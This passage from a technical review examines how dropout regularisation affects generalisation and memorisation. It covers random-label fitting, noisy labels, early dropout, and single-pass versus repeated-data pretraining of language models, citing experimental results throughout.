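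*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) defines effective capacity as the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach. A procedure that fits 91 per cent of a million random labels with dropout switched on has a very large effective capacity. Any bound that relies on dropout to keep every reachable network inside a small class must therefore fail for that network at that dropout rate.

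The theorem for two-layer networks survives because its class depends on α, which can differ between two networks trained in the same way on different labels. If a class fits every pattern of ±1 labels, the upper bound on its complexity, 2α√(rank/(βn)), must be at least 1. With a million images of 784 pixels and β = ½, this requires α to be at least 12.6, whereas fitting any balanced set of labels, real or random, requires only that α be at least 1.41. So on a large dataset the theory predicts that a two-layer network needs much larger flows to fit random labels, and that the dropout penalty discourages such flows. With only 12,000 images, the first requirement falls to 1.38, which is below 1.41, so the bound does not separate real labels from random ones.

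Zhang and colleagues propose checking whether a complexity measure differs between real and random labels, since a measure that takes the same value on both cannot explain generalisation. Arora and colleagues did not apply this check to α. It would be far more demanding than ranking four dropout rates.

The theory offers no such protection in deep networks. The standard Inception V3 has dropout just before the final classifier, so the layers below can memorise the labels and spread each answer over many units, which keeps the penalty small. The penalty account therefore explains why dropout did so little to stop this network from fitting random labels, and the capacity account does not apply.

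### Partly wrong labels

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) reports that suitably tuned regularisation, such as dropout, makes networks fit noise less well without harming generalisation on real data. It also finds that networks learn simple patterns first. These results support a weaker claim than a limit on capacity, namely that dropout can make memorisation harder than learning a real pattern, and that the right dropout rate exploits this difference. The two-layer theory suggests the same, although the experiments involve deeper networks.

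Two other experiments are less favourable. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained a nine-layer residual network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 10 per cent of the labels replaced at random. Networks with standard dropout could still overfit the wrong labels. The paper also tested "example-tied" dropout, which keeps some units always active and gives each training example a few units of its own. The network memorised answers in those private units, and dropping them all at test time removed most of the memorisation.

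The contrast makes sense in terms of the penalty. Under ordinary dropout, every unit eventually trains on every example, and the penalty is lowest when each answer is spread across many units, whether it is memorised or useful. Ordinary dropout therefore encourages the network to spread memorised answers instead of discarding them.

*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from networks trained on data with between 20 and 100 per cent of the labels shuffled. When only some labels are wrong, test accuracy rises early, peaks, and then falls as the network memorises. The hidden layers keep more information about the true classes than the outputs reflect. Simple classifiers that read a layer's activations often predict the true labels better than the network does, even though they are built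 from the same shuffled labels.

In preliminary runs, Ketha and Ramaswamy added dropout at a rate of 0.2 to small convolutional networks, after each fully connected layer, and to a residual network, before its last layer. The accuracy of the hidden-layer classifiers changed during training much as it did without dropout, except in some later layers of the networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where one of the two classifiers behaved differently early in training. They saw no significant difference for the residual network.

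A dropout rate of 0.2 on layers of 250 units gives a λ/r of 0.001. If the formula for linear layers is any guide, this penalty is weak, so the penalty account would predict a null result. The null result at this one low rate doesn't show whether a rate of 0.5 or more would have protected the test accuracy.

### Dropout against underfitting

Dropout can help even when a model is not overfitting. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) proposes "early dropout", which applies dropout only up to a certain training step. It is meant for models that do better without standard dropout, which the paper classes as underfitting models. Early dropout lowered their final training loss and improved their accuracy.

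The penalty cannot explain how a period of dropout could leave the network with a lower training loss. The training loss at a minimum of the dropout objective is at least as high as at a minimum of the training loss, and once the masks are removed the objective is the ordinary loss. If the training loss does end up lower, dropout must have changed the path of training. Two results on training dynamics agree with this. Thinning the backward pass sped up early learning in wide networks trained on digits, and dropout can limit the damage from steps that are too large. Both results come from two-layer networks, so they suggest a mechanism but don't establish it for large image models.

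The paper also proposes the reverse, "late dropout", for models that overfit. It distinguishes the two regimes by whether standard dropout helps. This rule is sensible in practice, but it cannot be used for prediction because applying it requires running the experiment first.

### Language models that see their data once

Pre-training a large language model usually takes a single pass over a huge body of text. Because no example repeats, there is on average no generalisation gap for dropout to shrink, and the penalty can only move the solution away from the one with the lowest loss.

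Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT, which fills in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with dropout at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and with early dropout, which is applied only during the first 35 per cent of training.

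Models without dropout came out best on every measure:

- They had a lower loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models more often gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy.
- After fine-tuning, BERT answered questions about a passage better, and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Higher dropout rates did more harm. Early dropout also hurt these models, although it had helped in the 2023 result.

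This fits the penalty account well and agrees with Mori and Mignacco's result that, on fresh examples, the best dropout rate is zero once the learning rate is optimal. Published models had moved toward lower dropout rates before anyone ran the comparison. Liu and colleagues trace the fall from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and note that the LLaMA report does not mention dropout.

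Liu and colleagues also edited facts stored in the BERT models. With one method, which uses gradients to adjust weights, edits succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. A second method, which edits activations, showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them. This fits the theory, since the dropout penalty falls when a network splits a unit into copies, but the support is weak because it comes from only one of the two methods.

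### Language models that see their data many times

High-quality text is running short, so developers increasingly train on the same text repeatedly, which makes the generalisation gap reappear. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, trained T5, a model that fills in missing spans of text, on subsets of a web corpus with the amount of computation fixed. The base-size model predicted 64.6 per cent of masked tokens correctly after a single pass over 34 billion tokens, and 61.7 per cent after 256 passes over 134 million. Larger models overfitted more, and Xue and colleagues traced this to the number of parameters by varying parameters and computation separately.

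Most standard regularisers helped little, but dropout was highly effective. It could also start after the first few passes through the data, which let the model learn faster at the beginning. The delay makes sense because every token in the first pass is new, so there is nothing yet to overfit. Early dropout has the opposite timing and suits a different problem.

Xue and colleagues add that dropout needs retuning as models grow. This could be because a fixed dropout rate regularises wider models less, or simply because larger models overfit more and need more of any regulariser. Telling these explanations apart would take something like the λ/r comparison that the MovieLens table allows.

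How much repetition it takes to matter is now fairly clear. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on an equal amount of fresh text. The extra loss followed a single formula:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (number of passes − 1) · parameters / unique tokens.

Two passes over ten unique tokens per parameter give z = 0.1 and an extra loss of about 0.002, which is barely measurable. Eleven passes over one unique token per parameter give z = 10 and about 0.24. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If dropout helps by shrinking the gap, its value should rise with z, and it should be useless or harmful when z is near zero. The results of Liu and colleagues and of Xue and colleagues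 sit at the two ends of that scale, but nobody has measured dropout's benefit along it. (Chai and Xiong do test a method called BPE-dropout, but that splits words into tokens differently on each pass and switches off no units. It helped only under heavy repetition.)

Recent work on training with repeated data has focused more on regularisers other than dropout. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million unique tokens and found that weight decay much stronger than usual accounted for most of the improvement. For a model with 257 million parameters, tuning weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data lowered the validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

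They also added a second loss, computed on a copy of the text with a random share of the tokens masked. The extra gain grew from about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that this gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text at 200 to 400 million tokens. Masking tokens resembles dropout on the inputs and has a similar rationale. Xu and colleagues prove in a simplified model that masking stops a network from relying on details peculiar to one passage. Their gains therefore support training on damaged inputs, but they did not test whether dropout on hidden units would add anything to strong weight decay.

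Fine-tuning and specialised training also reuse small datasets, so dropout still makes sense there. Liu and colleagues kept dropout when fine-tuning BERT, at a rate of 0.15 for the sentence-judging task, because fine-tuning makes more than one pass over the data. They did not test fine-tuning without dropout. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) studies continued pre-training on scarce specialist text, where repeating mathematical material improved accuracy up to a point and then led to overfitting. It finds that overfitting affects some tokens more than others, and argues for regularisation that depends on how predictable each token is.

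Ordinary dropout already has some dependence of this kind, since its quadratic penalty nearly vanishes on confident predictions. On repeated text, this may be the opposite of what is needed. The model predicts memorised tokens confidently, so the penalty is weakest where overfitting has gone furthest.
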